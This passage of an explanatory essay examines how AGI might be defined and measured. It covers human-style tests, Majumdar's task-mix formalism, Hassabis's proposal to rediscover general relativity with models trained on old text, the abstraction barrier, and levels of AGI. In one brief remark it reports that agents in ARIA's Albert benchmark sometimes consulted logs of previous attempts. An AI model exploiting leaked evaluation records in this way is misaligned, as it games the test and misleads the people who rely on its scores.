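A deeper objection is that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. *a bad definition of agi* illustrates this with tines, fictional creatures that each consist of four wolf-like animals. One animal alone is no smarter than a wolf, but the four together can hold a conversation. An AI whose intelligence also came from simpler parts working together might be as capable as a person and still fail a test modelled on the parts of a human mind.

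Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test individual abilities. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to cover for a missing ability, as when it rereads a very long record of past conversations because it can't form new memories. They argue that this is inefficient and breaks down when a job involves weeks of accumulated detail. If that is right, a test of ordinary work lasting several weeks should also reveal the failure. If a later system can work from its notes for a year without trouble, an employer would learn very little from its score of zero for memory.

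There is some evidence that human tests can mislead when given to AI. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behaviour in matching practical tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Sexism and racism are attitudes, not abilities, so the result doesn't show that a maths or memory test would fail in the same way, but it does show that someone has to check whether it would.

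A short test can stand in for a wide range of tasks when people take it, because people who do well at one task tend to do well at others. Krakauer looked for a similar pattern in AI by comparing models' scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. One common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group contained just four models, so the drop is tentative, and 64% is still slightly above the usual human range. Even a strong common factor wouldn't make it safe to use the human tests on AI, because Krakauer's method compares models with one another. Their scores could rise and fall together even if all of them saw much worse than people do.

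A definition can also leave unclear how much help the system may have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates Hendrycks and colleagues highly for naming their comparison group precisely, but finds that they don't say whether it is enough for a system to perform a task when prompted. For example, a system might recite your shopping list when you ask for it but not mention it as you leave for the shops.

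### "Human-level" at what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" can't define anything by itself, because there is no agreement on which people to test, what mix of tasks to use or how to combine the results. Human abilities are adapted to a particular environment. We easily follow hints in conversation but are bad at adding up thousands of long numbers, so a different mix of tasks would make us look much less general.

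Majumdar therefore writes the claim that a system is AGI as a statement with five parts:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

A is the system and T is the set of tasks. The distribution μ gives how often each task comes up, Π measures performance, and B is the budget of computing, time and tools. The system has to meet nine conditions, including learning within a task and coping with small changes to it. The simplest condition is breadth:

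P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

On a task τ drawn at random from μ, the system must reach the pass mark θ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the highest failure rate you will tolerate.

Suppose a system counts as broad enough if it fails at most 10% of tasks, and one system passes 98% of written tasks but only 60% of those that involve reading a diagram. In a law office where one task in twenty involves a diagram, it passes 96% of the tasks and is broad enough. It passes only 79% in an engineering office where half the tasks involve a diagram, so it is too narrow for the work there.

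Majumdar's proof that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks uses a more extreme case. It compares a world containing only a task the system does well with a world containing only a task it does badly. This shows that the verdict can change, but not that it would change between realistic mixes of work. For example, a system that passed 99% of both written and diagram tasks would satisfy both offices.

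Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can overturn the verdict, which goes further than the theorem does. The proof adds tasks that the system fails, and their share has to be larger than the tolerated failure rate. A tiny change can overturn the verdict only if the system was barely passing. For example, if you tolerate a 5% failure rate and the system currently fails 1% of tasks, a change has to shift at least 4% of the mix to make it fail the breadth condition.

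Majumdar also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Similar limits apply to almost any question about what programs do, yet engineers still test particular programs every day. So the argument is a valid objection to claims that a system is or isn't AGI when they don't specify the tasks, but not to a definition that does. Majumdar doesn't dispute that AI is becoming more capable.

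Legg's definition avoids part of the problem by checking every task separately, so he doesn't have to decide how often diagrams come up at work. Majumdar proves that a system's lowest average score over all possible mixes of tasks equals its score on its worst task. Anyone who wants a verdict that holds for every mix must therefore check every task, as Legg does. He still has to decide whether reading diagrams is on the list, and which diagrams to use.

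Hendrycks and colleagues report an average, so they have to choose how much each of the ten domains counts. They weighted the domains equally for breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%. Doubling the weight of vision and the two kinds of long-term memory instead would lower it to 50%.

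## Would rediscovering general relativity show full AGI?

Full AGI has to match the most exceptional things people have done, and Demis Hassabis has proposed using one of them as a test. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he suggested training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this could test for AGI, according to an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026). He has also described a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system would have to arrive at special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

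Hassabis has made the same point with the game of Go, which AI plays better than any human. He asks whether AI could have invented a game as good. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he said the systems of the time would not be able to handle such a vague request. They did well with very specific goals, such as finding a faster way to multiply matrices, and reached them in small steps. He doubted that such a system could have come up with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

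Hassabis treats the Einstein test as one requirement for full AGI, but he also demands breadth, much as Legg does. In heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, "And I mean all". He also says there that solving somebody else's conjecture isn't enough, because a new Einstein would come up with groundbreaking conjectures, and that he wants the equivalent of a Picasso or a Mozart too. In an earlier interview, he asked for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks.

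### What physics had by 1911

By 1911 most of the ingredients of general relativity were in print. Special relativity starts from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and everyone measures the same speed of light. It follows that people moving relative to each other disagree about how much time passes between two events. In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime. He showed that, although observers disagree about times and distances, they all agree on a combination called the interval:

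ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

Here dt is the time between two nearby events, dx, dy and dz are the distances between them in three directions, and c is the speed of light.

Special relativity had two obvious gaps. It covered only observers who aren't accelerating, and it conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, in which the Sun's pull acts instantly at any distance. In 1907 Einstein had what he later called his happiest thought, that someone in a closed lift can't tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, because objects fall to the floor the same way in both cases. In 1911 he used this idea, the equivalence principle, to predict that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 0.83 arcseconds (a degree contains 3,600).

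Observations gave physicists little reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. In the essay *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) points out that the theory had only one known anomaly. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explained all but about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century, roughly the width of a small coin seen from 100 metres. Astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, caused the rest.

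The mathematics also existed already. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces with any number of dimensions in 1854, and in 1900 Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita published a method of calculating with them, now called tensor calculus. Equations written with it keep the same form in any coordinates. Few physicists had any use for it, and Einstein had not yet learned it.

### What Einstein added by 1915

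Einstein's new idea was that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. The coefficients in Minkowski's formula are the same everywhere. Einstein let them vary from place to place:

ds² = Σ gᵢₖ dxᵢ dxₖ

The sum runs over the four dimensions, and the ten different coefficients gᵢₖ describe both the geometry of spacetime and the gravitational field. A planet then stays in orbit without a force because it follows the straightest path available, which curves around the Sun.

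He still had to work out how matter determines the curvature. In 1912 he turned to a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who identified Riemann's measure of curvature as the right tool. As Zahavy tells it, they came very close to the final equations and then rejected them, because they wrongly believed that they didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The equations they published in 1913 gave Mercury an extra 18 arcseconds instead of 43. Einstein defended them for two years before he gave them up, and in November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit. The fourth, on 25 November, contained the final equations, which in modern notation are:

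Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side is the curvature, which you can calculate from the coefficients gᵢₖ. On the right, T describes the matter and energy, and κ is a constant that sets how strongly they curve spacetime. The theory also doubled the predicted bending of starlight to about 1.7 arcseconds.

Zahavy uses this history to argue that discovery takes more than finding patterns in data. An AI that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no errors in Newton's theory. If it had noticed the error in Mercury's orbit, adding the planet Vulcan would have been a simpler fix than replacing the geometry of space. Einstein invented a hypothesis to explain something puzzling, which philosophers call abduction. Zahavy believes language models are structurally incapable of it.

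But he also concedes that an AI searching for inconsistencies in the literature could plausibly have noticed that the theories clashed, and that a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have derived general relativity from them. This makes 1911 a rather generous cutoff, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, arguably his most original insight. The system would still have to connect gravity with curvature and find the right equations, but a 1906 cutoff would be a harder test of imagination.

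### How to run the test

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events. The test therefore requires a new model trained only on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) calls this the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but leaves open whether such models can reason as well as modern ones.

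The guarantee holds only if all the text is old. In April 2026 the largest model of this kind was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained it on English text from before 1931 and built a filter to catch later text, but an early version could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The released model still contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from library records with the wrong date, or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes. The best modern software for transcribing scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts.

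A single stray book could spoil the Einstein test by leaking the theory. For example, Minkowski's 1908 lecture on spacetime belongs in the corpus, but it appeared in English in a 1923 collection that also contains Einstein's full account of general relativity. Testers can look for leaks by asking the model about later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and counts correct answers about events after the cutoff as leakage. However, a modern model chose the events, so they tend to be well known. A test like this would probably find a leak about the First World War but could easily miss a footnote on the curvature of spacetime.

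Even a clean corpus would contain little about the years just before the cutoff, which matter most. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how well a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff could predict histories of successive years. Its performance worsened gradually, starting well before the cutoff, partly because the court chronicles for the years after 1820 date from 1856. Because people take time to write about events, a model with a 1911 cutoff would likewise be trained on a great deal about Newton and very little about the equivalence principle. If it were trained only on English text, as talkie is, it would also miss the original papers, since Einstein and Minkowski wrote in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their method in French.

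The corpus would also be small. Talkie's corpus has 260 billion tokens (word fragments), while Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion, nearly 60 times as many. Old text is also lower in quality. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

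With the model trained, the testers have to decide what to ask it, and every prompt gives something away.

| Prompt | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Find the most important problem in physics and solve it | Almost nothing |
| Reconcile gravity with special relativity | Which problem to work on |
| Do this using the equivalence principle and tensor calculus | The problem and the tools |
| Find equations for a curved spacetime that reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak | The central idea |

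Answering the last prompt would be impressive, but Zahavy thinks an AI could plausibly do roughly that derivation already. The first prompt is closest to what Hassabis means when he talks about inventing Go.

Grading is relatively easy because general relativity makes exact predictions. The system's equations should predict the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit without any adjustment. They should also predict that the Sun bends starlight by 1.7 arcseconds, since a figure of 0.83 would only repeat Einstein's 1911 result. It is harder to decide how to grade a good theory that turns out to be wrong. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity. It predicted no bending of light and turned Mercury's orbit slightly the wrong way, but Einstein took it seriously as a rival. A system that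 came up with Nordström's theory by itself would fail the test, even though it had done something very few physicists could do.

### Attempts with models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to the Einstein test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, 张 reports, drawing on an article in Nature. Hla described observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment, a substantial hint. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers failed.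 Usually it imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

Hla's model had poor training data for learning physics. The description of *GPT-1905*, a related model of his with a slightly later cutoff, lists about 40 billion tokens from English-language books and newspapers. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by 2026 standards.

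Talkie is four times as large, but it can't be used for the Einstein test because its training cutoff comes fifteen years after general relativity. Levine and colleagues used models trained on text from the same period to test a different kind of discovery, whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to write Python programs from a few examples. All its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, when shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size.

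These failures are weak evidence about what AI can discover. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That 2022 system often got simple arithmetic wrong, so no one would expect a similar model to derive general relativity. The models most likely to pass the test were all trained on text about general relativity, and the models trained only on earlier text are far too weak. Until someone finds a way to train a much stronger model on old text, perhaps by also training it on problems it generates, a failed Einstein test will mostly reflect the shortage of text.

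Some researchers have therefore looked for versions of the test that work with modern systems. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, to make a model reconstruct the solution instead of reciting it. This makes recall harder but can't rule it out. A model trained on thousands of pages about relativity might recognise a lift accelerating through space however the puzzle describes it.

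Another way is to make up the physics. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built a benchmark called Albert in which AI agents have to discover the rules of simulated worlds, which aren't in any book. However, ARIA found that the agents sometimes looked through logs of previous attempts when they could access them. ARIA also runs each model three times in each world and counts the best result, which is generous. A model with a 30% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in three tries about 66% of the time.

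One experiment supports Zahavy's worry about learning from data alone. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. According to 张, it produced a different law for each planetary system, each with its own errors. The model was specialised for orbits, so the experiment doesn't show how a system that can reason in words and test its own guesses would do.

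### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that even a much larger historical model wouldn't rediscover general relativity, because of what they call the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world and acting on it, then spent centuries testing and refining them. Language models learn from the writing that resulted. They are very good at recombining the concepts in it, but on this argument they have no mechanism for extracting a new concept from raw observations. Any superhuman performance would then come from speed and memory, and a single system might never get past the level of AGI.

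Alexander Lerchner, the co-author who formulated the hypothesis, holds a stronger view. He argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols with physical reality.

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it limited to pre-Newtonian science. This removes the problem of the small corpus. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

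They are probably right about that model, but the example doesn't show much about AI, because no single human made all of that progress either. Many physicists and mathematicians worked on it over more than two centuries, and we don't conclude that any one of them was unable to form new concepts. Hassabis's version is fairer because it covers only a few years of work, most of it by one person with a mathematician's help.

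The distance is so short, though, that it is hard to say whether Einstein needed a new concept or a new combination of old ones. Riemann had already described curved space, and Minkowski had already introduced spacetime. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), which makes an argument similar to Lerchner's, says that ideas must exist before they can be combined, and that open-ended intelligence must also invent new ones. "Gravity is the curvature of spacetime" could count as either a combination or an invention. Anyone who uses the barrier to predict what AI can't do needs a way to tell the two apart in advance, because otherwise they can call any success recombination after it happens.

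Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question. They suggest that AI might get past it by learning directly from sensors and experiments, and Zahavy recommends training on physically realistic simulations. Experiments take time, so this progress would be slower than progress that needs only computing. Genewein and colleagues also think that a large group of AI systems could become far more capable than an AGI even if each member stayed behind the barrier.

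### Do AI's mathematical results break the barrier?

The best evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people have written comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Genewein and colleagues list several more results from that year:

- OpenAI's systems proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.
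- AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain problems, and a computer checked the proof.
- OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs.

Nobody could do this by looking up the answers, because none existed. But for all three named problems, mathematicians had already defined the terms, stated the question precisely and decided it was worth answering. A proof is also either correct or not, so a system can discard failed attempts as it goes. Einstein had no statement to prove in 1911. He had to decide that gravity was the problem, and nobody could have told him in 1913 that he was on the right track.

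The distinction isn't absolute, because mathematicians often invent new concepts in order to prove something. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" while working on problems that included Fermat's Last Theorem, and the idea became central to modern algebra. Something like this may have happened on a small scale with the Erdős conjecture. 张 reports that Mullainathan calls the result a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small abstractions instead of simply searching through possibilities. Mullainathan adds that it still drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote in May, before several of the year's biggest results, that AI systems were mostly reusing techniques they had absorbed, which is also a fair description of much human mathematics.

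If Mullainathan is right, AI can form at least modest new abstractions, which counts against the strictest version of the barrier. The results don't show whether AI can form concepts from physical observations, because mathematics doesn't require such observations. They also don't meet Hassabis's standard, since he wants the system to supply the conjecture. Better evidence would be a definition or conjecture that an AI proposed unprompted and that mathematicians then used in their own work.

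### Should a test of AGI exclude almost everyone?

Almost no one would pass the Einstein test. Most physicists in 1911 had access to the same papers as Einstein, but only he found general relativity. If failing the test meant lacking general intelligence, nearly everyone who has ever lived would lack it.

This is a good objection to using the test for minimal AGI, but full AGI includes exceptional feats by definition. Some people go further and reject any definition that most humans meet, because so much of what matters in science and technology comes from a small minority. It also makes sense to hold a model to the standard of a whole population rather than one person, because a developer can run a million copies of it and set each to work on a different problem. The human population has included both Einstein and Mozart, though no one person had the talents of both.

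That doesn't make one discovery evidence of breadth. A system could derive the field equations and still fail to release a supplier's invoices when the credit note arrives. Legg objects to tests built on a single achievement for this reason. Hassabis can reply that he never meant the test to stand alone, since he also requires every human ability and consistency. Testers could also use more than one discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing whether AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. A system that also found natural selection from the biology of 1857, and quantum mechanics from the physics of 1924, would be much harder to dismiss as a specialist in gravity, but it would still have shown only that it can do science. A pass would therefore demonstrate one of the hardest parts of full AGI, and the rest would need other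 tests.

Hindsight is harder to deal with, because everyone involved in the test knows the answer. By choosing 1911 and asking about gravity, they already reveal to the system that the problem is ready to be solved. Graders may also read too much into a vague answer, as someone might with the separate pulses of light in Hla's experiment. The danger grows with the number of attempts. If a system has only a 0.5% chance of writing down the right equations in any one attempt, there is a better than 99% chance that it will do so at least once in 1,000 attempts. A grader who knows general relativity can then pick out the successful attempt, whereas Einstein had to recognise the right equations himself.

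The best remedy is to make the system choose a single theory and explain why it prefers that theory to the alternatives. The testers could set the pass mark for its predictions about Mercury and starlight beforehand. They could also mix in questions about problems that nobody solved at the time, so that a question about gravity would no longer be a clue. Asking for a theory that goes beyond today's physics would remove hindsight entirely and let researchers test the strongest models instead of weak historical ones. But the result might take years to check, just as Einstein's prediction about starlight had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919.

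## Is AGI a threshold or a point on a continuum?

Legg and Hassabis both treat AGI as a threshold that a system either has or hasn't crossed. But Legg has co-written three papers in which general intelligence is a matter of degree. On that view, there is no exact date on which AI becomes AGI, just as there is no exact date on which a child becomes tall. The distinction affects whether people should prepare for one big event or for a long series of changes with no obvious beginning.

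### A scale with no pass mark

The purest continuum is the formula in Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which was meant to compare people, dogs, flies and chatbots on one scale. IQ scores wouldn't work because they only place a person relative to a group's average, set at 100. Machines can differ by many orders of magnitude, and the average machine keeps changing, so Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. They based it on rewards because you can't explain a task to an animal, but you can give it food for doing the right thing. They also didn't want to assume that a machine would understand instructions.

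Their formula is a weighted sum of the rewards an agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit in K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, halves that environment's weight. An agent's score rises whenever it earns more reward in any environment, and the formula sets no level at which intelligence becomes general.

No computer can calculate this score. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the main obstacle is that no program can work out K, the length of the shortest description, for every environment. If one could, you could use it to write a search program that goes through environments one by one until it finds and prints one with no description shorter than a million bits. The search program might be only ten thousand bits long, yet it would itself be a description of that environment, which is a contradiction. Researchers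 can find a short description of an environment, but in general they can't prove that no shorter one exists.

The top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI starts by treating every environment a computer could simulate as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more likely. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Another agent may beat AIXI in a particular environment, but none can score higher on the formula. AIXI is impossible to compute, so real systems can only approximate it.

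Genewein and colleagues use this scale in *From AGI to ASI*, with AIXI at the upper end and two markers below it: AGI at roughly the level of the median person, and ASI at the point where a system outperforms large groups of experts. They deliberately keep both positions approximate because their argument requires only a large gap between them. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also begins with a "continuum of general intelligence", then describes four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

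The formula supports the idea of a continuum better than it supports the markers. Nobody can calculate a score for a person or a machine, so nobody can say how far apart AGI and ASI are on the scale. Genewein and colleagues say they don't mean their use of the formula literally. They also think that AIXI, as a method of learning, should be compared with the method used to train a language model, not with the finished model. People can also do more with better education and technology, which would move the AGI marker upwards over time. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by defining AGI relative to people today.

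### Five levels of performance

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, offers a more practical scale. It replaces the single threshold with five levels of performance and separates narrow systems from general ones at each level. The scale is modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation, which let people discuss partly automated cars without first agreeing on when a car truly drives itself.

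| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
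| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

To reach a level as a general system, an AI has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding. They rated it Emerging overall because it was no better than Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The ratings are three years old, but they show how the scale applies to a system with uneven abilities.

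Competing definitions of AGI correspond to different levels on the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, were describing Emerging AGI. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional AGI. Morris and colleagues put Legg's definition at the Competent level.

That last placement is only approximate, because a system could meet Legg's standard without being a Competent AGI, or the reverse. From level 2 upwards, a system is compared on each task with adults who already have the relevant skill. To translate a Japanese lease, it would have to match the median person who can translate Japanese, whereas Legg's typical adult can't read the lease. But a Competent AGI only has to succeed at most tasks, while Legg allows no failures on anything people can typically do.

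A scale with five levels still has five thresholds. A system that moves from the 49th percentile to the 51st gets a new label, though it has hardly changed. Morris and colleagues also single out one threshold, saying that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". They also warn that progress between levels may be uneven, because a system that learns how to learn new skills could then advance faster.

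### Degrees of generality

The table has five levels of performance but only two kinds of scope. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees as well, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how broad it is. Above a null level for systems that can't do anything, they propose five levels:

- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game
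- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- **G.3:** several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains
- **G.5:** every human cognitive task in every domain

Morris and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance, and that range can be wider or narrower. Only their table reduces generality to two columns. Combining the two scales would give a grid of 25 cells, with AlphaGo at G.1 and level 4.

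The new scale has its own problem, because a system's level depends on how the domains are counted. Suppose a system is good at law, medicine and accounting but bad at everyday tasks like planning a trip or following the plot of a film. If everyday life is one domain, the system covers three out of four and reaches G.4. If everyday life is five domains, it covers three out of eight and stays at G.3. The levels are also very wide. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5, a model from 2022, at G.3, and a much broader system would also be at G.3 until it covered more than half of the domains.

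Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate AI agents for autonomy, for how much they can affect their surroundings, and for the complexity of the goals they can pursue. AlphaGo gets a higher rating than ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy, because it can play a game of Go without human oversight, but lower ratings on the other three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the four ratings as a profile and don't add them up.

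### Why uneven systems are hard to rank

If two systems are each better at different tasks, you can't say which is further along the continuum until you decide how much each task counts. In an office, for example, 80% of the tasks might be short, such as answering a client's question, and the other 20% might be projects that last for weeks and take up half of everyone's working hours. System A is quick and well informed but loses track of long projects, while System B manages projects well but often misses the point of a short question.

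| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks done correctly | 90% | 60% |
| Projects done correctly | 40% | 80% |
| Average, weighted by number of tasks | **80%** | 64% |
| Average, weighted by working hours | 65% | **70%** |

A is ahead if you count tasks, but B is ahead if you count hours. Both are reasonable ways to weight the same week's work in the same office. A is ahead whenever short tasks have more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the weight.

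If a system counts as AGI when it does two-thirds of the work correctly, then only A qualifies when work is measured by number of tasks, and only B qualifies when it is measured by working hours. More testing wouldn't settle which system is an AGI, because everyone already agrees on the results.

This is as serious a problem for a continuum as for a single line based on an average, because putting A and B at different points on a scale also means turning their profiles into single numbers. Legg and Hutter recognised that how to weight different areas is a fundamental question for human tests as well as their own. Their formula gives simpler environments more weight, but an environment's complexity, K, depends on the programming language used to describe it. Translating from one language to another takes an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the language can change K by only a limited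 amount, which theorists often ignore. But if the interpreter is 100 bits long, an environment's weight could change by a factor of up to 2^100, a 31-digit number and more than enough to reverse the order of two systems with uneven profiles.

Some comparisons don't need weights. A system C that did 95% of the short tasks and 85% of the projects correctly would be ahead of both A and B whatever the weights. If each new generation of models is better than the last at everything, it makes sense to say AI is progressing along a continuum, even though many pairs of models have no clear order.

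Legg's rule for minimal AGI, which applies to every task separately, doesn't need weights either. In an office where people get 85% of both kinds of work right, A and B would fail it and C would pass. So uneven profiles are a problem for a threshold based on an average, but not for one that requires success on every task. The disadvantage of such a threshold is that it gives no information about the systems below it. A system might do nearly all the office's work for years and still fail because it can't read a wiring diagram. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since today's models already are. The stricter the rule, the more superhuman abilities a system is likely to have by the time it qualifies.

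### What makes the human level special?

Todd accepts that performance and generality are both continuous and that any cutoff for AGI is arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is a natural place to put one. An AI that can do fewer things than a person is a tool that makes its users more productive. An AI that can do almost everything a person does could act independently, and would be more like additional workers, or even a new species. Electricity, computers and the internet were tools, and economic growth continued at about 2% a year. Todd thinks extra labour that can also do scientific research could make growth much faster.

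The difference between a tool and a worker is real but gradual. An AI that needs a person's attention for half of the day is clearly a tool, and one that needs none is clearly doing the job of a worker. Mollick thought he could give his AI-designed business a serious try with a few hours of human work a week, which falls between these. If a manager supervises one AI agent this year, ten next year and a hundred the year after, there is no single day on which the agents change from tools to workers. Todd's argument is strongest at the very end of that process, because the few tasks that still need people can hold back all the others.

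Todd himself would rather replace AGI with more precise milestones. His list includes AI that can automate:

- coding
- AI research and development
- most important remote work, at no more than the cost of a skilled person
- scientific research
- the production of what AI itself needs, such as chips, solar panels and software

Todd thinks AI could automate its own research before it can do most other jobs. If that is right, one of the most important thresholds comes before AGI, and a government that waits for AGI before acting will act too late. He suggests counting AI research as automated once losing the AI would set progress back further than losing the entire human research staff. This test gives a definite crossing point even though AI's contribution grows gradually. That point would be hard to measure, however, if the AI and the staff depended on each other so much that removing either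 one nearly stopped research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose milestones Todd describes, counts a system as ASI if it beats the best people at nearly every cognitive task by twice as much as those people beat the median professional. This definition sets a cutoff on a continuum without implying that anything special happens there. But it requires measuring both gaps on a common scale, which percentiles don't provide.

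### Contracts, laws and forecasts

People need cutoffs even where no natural one exists. Suppose an AI company agrees to share its technology with an investor until it builds AGI. The two will eventually have to agree on whether it has, and a court couldn't settle a dispute between them by saying that AGI is a continuum. A law that requires a licence for AGI also needs a cutoff, and a forecast that gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 can't be scored without a definition.

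Without a cutoff, claims that AGI has arrived can't be confirmed or refuted. For example, in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither statement specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

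People mature gradually, but the law sets an age of majority, often eighteen, so that courts know who can sign a contract. The need for a clear rule is also a good reason to have a cutoff for AGI, but that cutoff would be a convention, as the age of majority is. Different purposes can also have different cutoffs, just as many countries set different ages for driving, voting and drawing a pension. An AI safety law might use a cutoff based on dangerous abilities, while a contract between two companies might use one based on revenue or the share of jobs a system can do.

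### Can gradual progress have sudden effects?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" and argue that AGI is not a milestone with immediate effects. In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this possibility, AI would have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions.

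There are good reasons to expect an AI system's effects to lag behind its abilities. Morris and colleagues define AGI by potential rather than actual use because legal, ethical and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of the workplace. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that generality alone isn't enough to transform society. Research on general-purpose technologies suggests that a technology must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to further inventions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a fully general AI would probably do many of these things. A system could therefore pass Legg's test and leave nearly every office unchanged at first.

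But this doesn't show that the effects will be gradual. A trivial exception is that if a contract or law attaches consequences to the word AGI, crossing the line matters at once.

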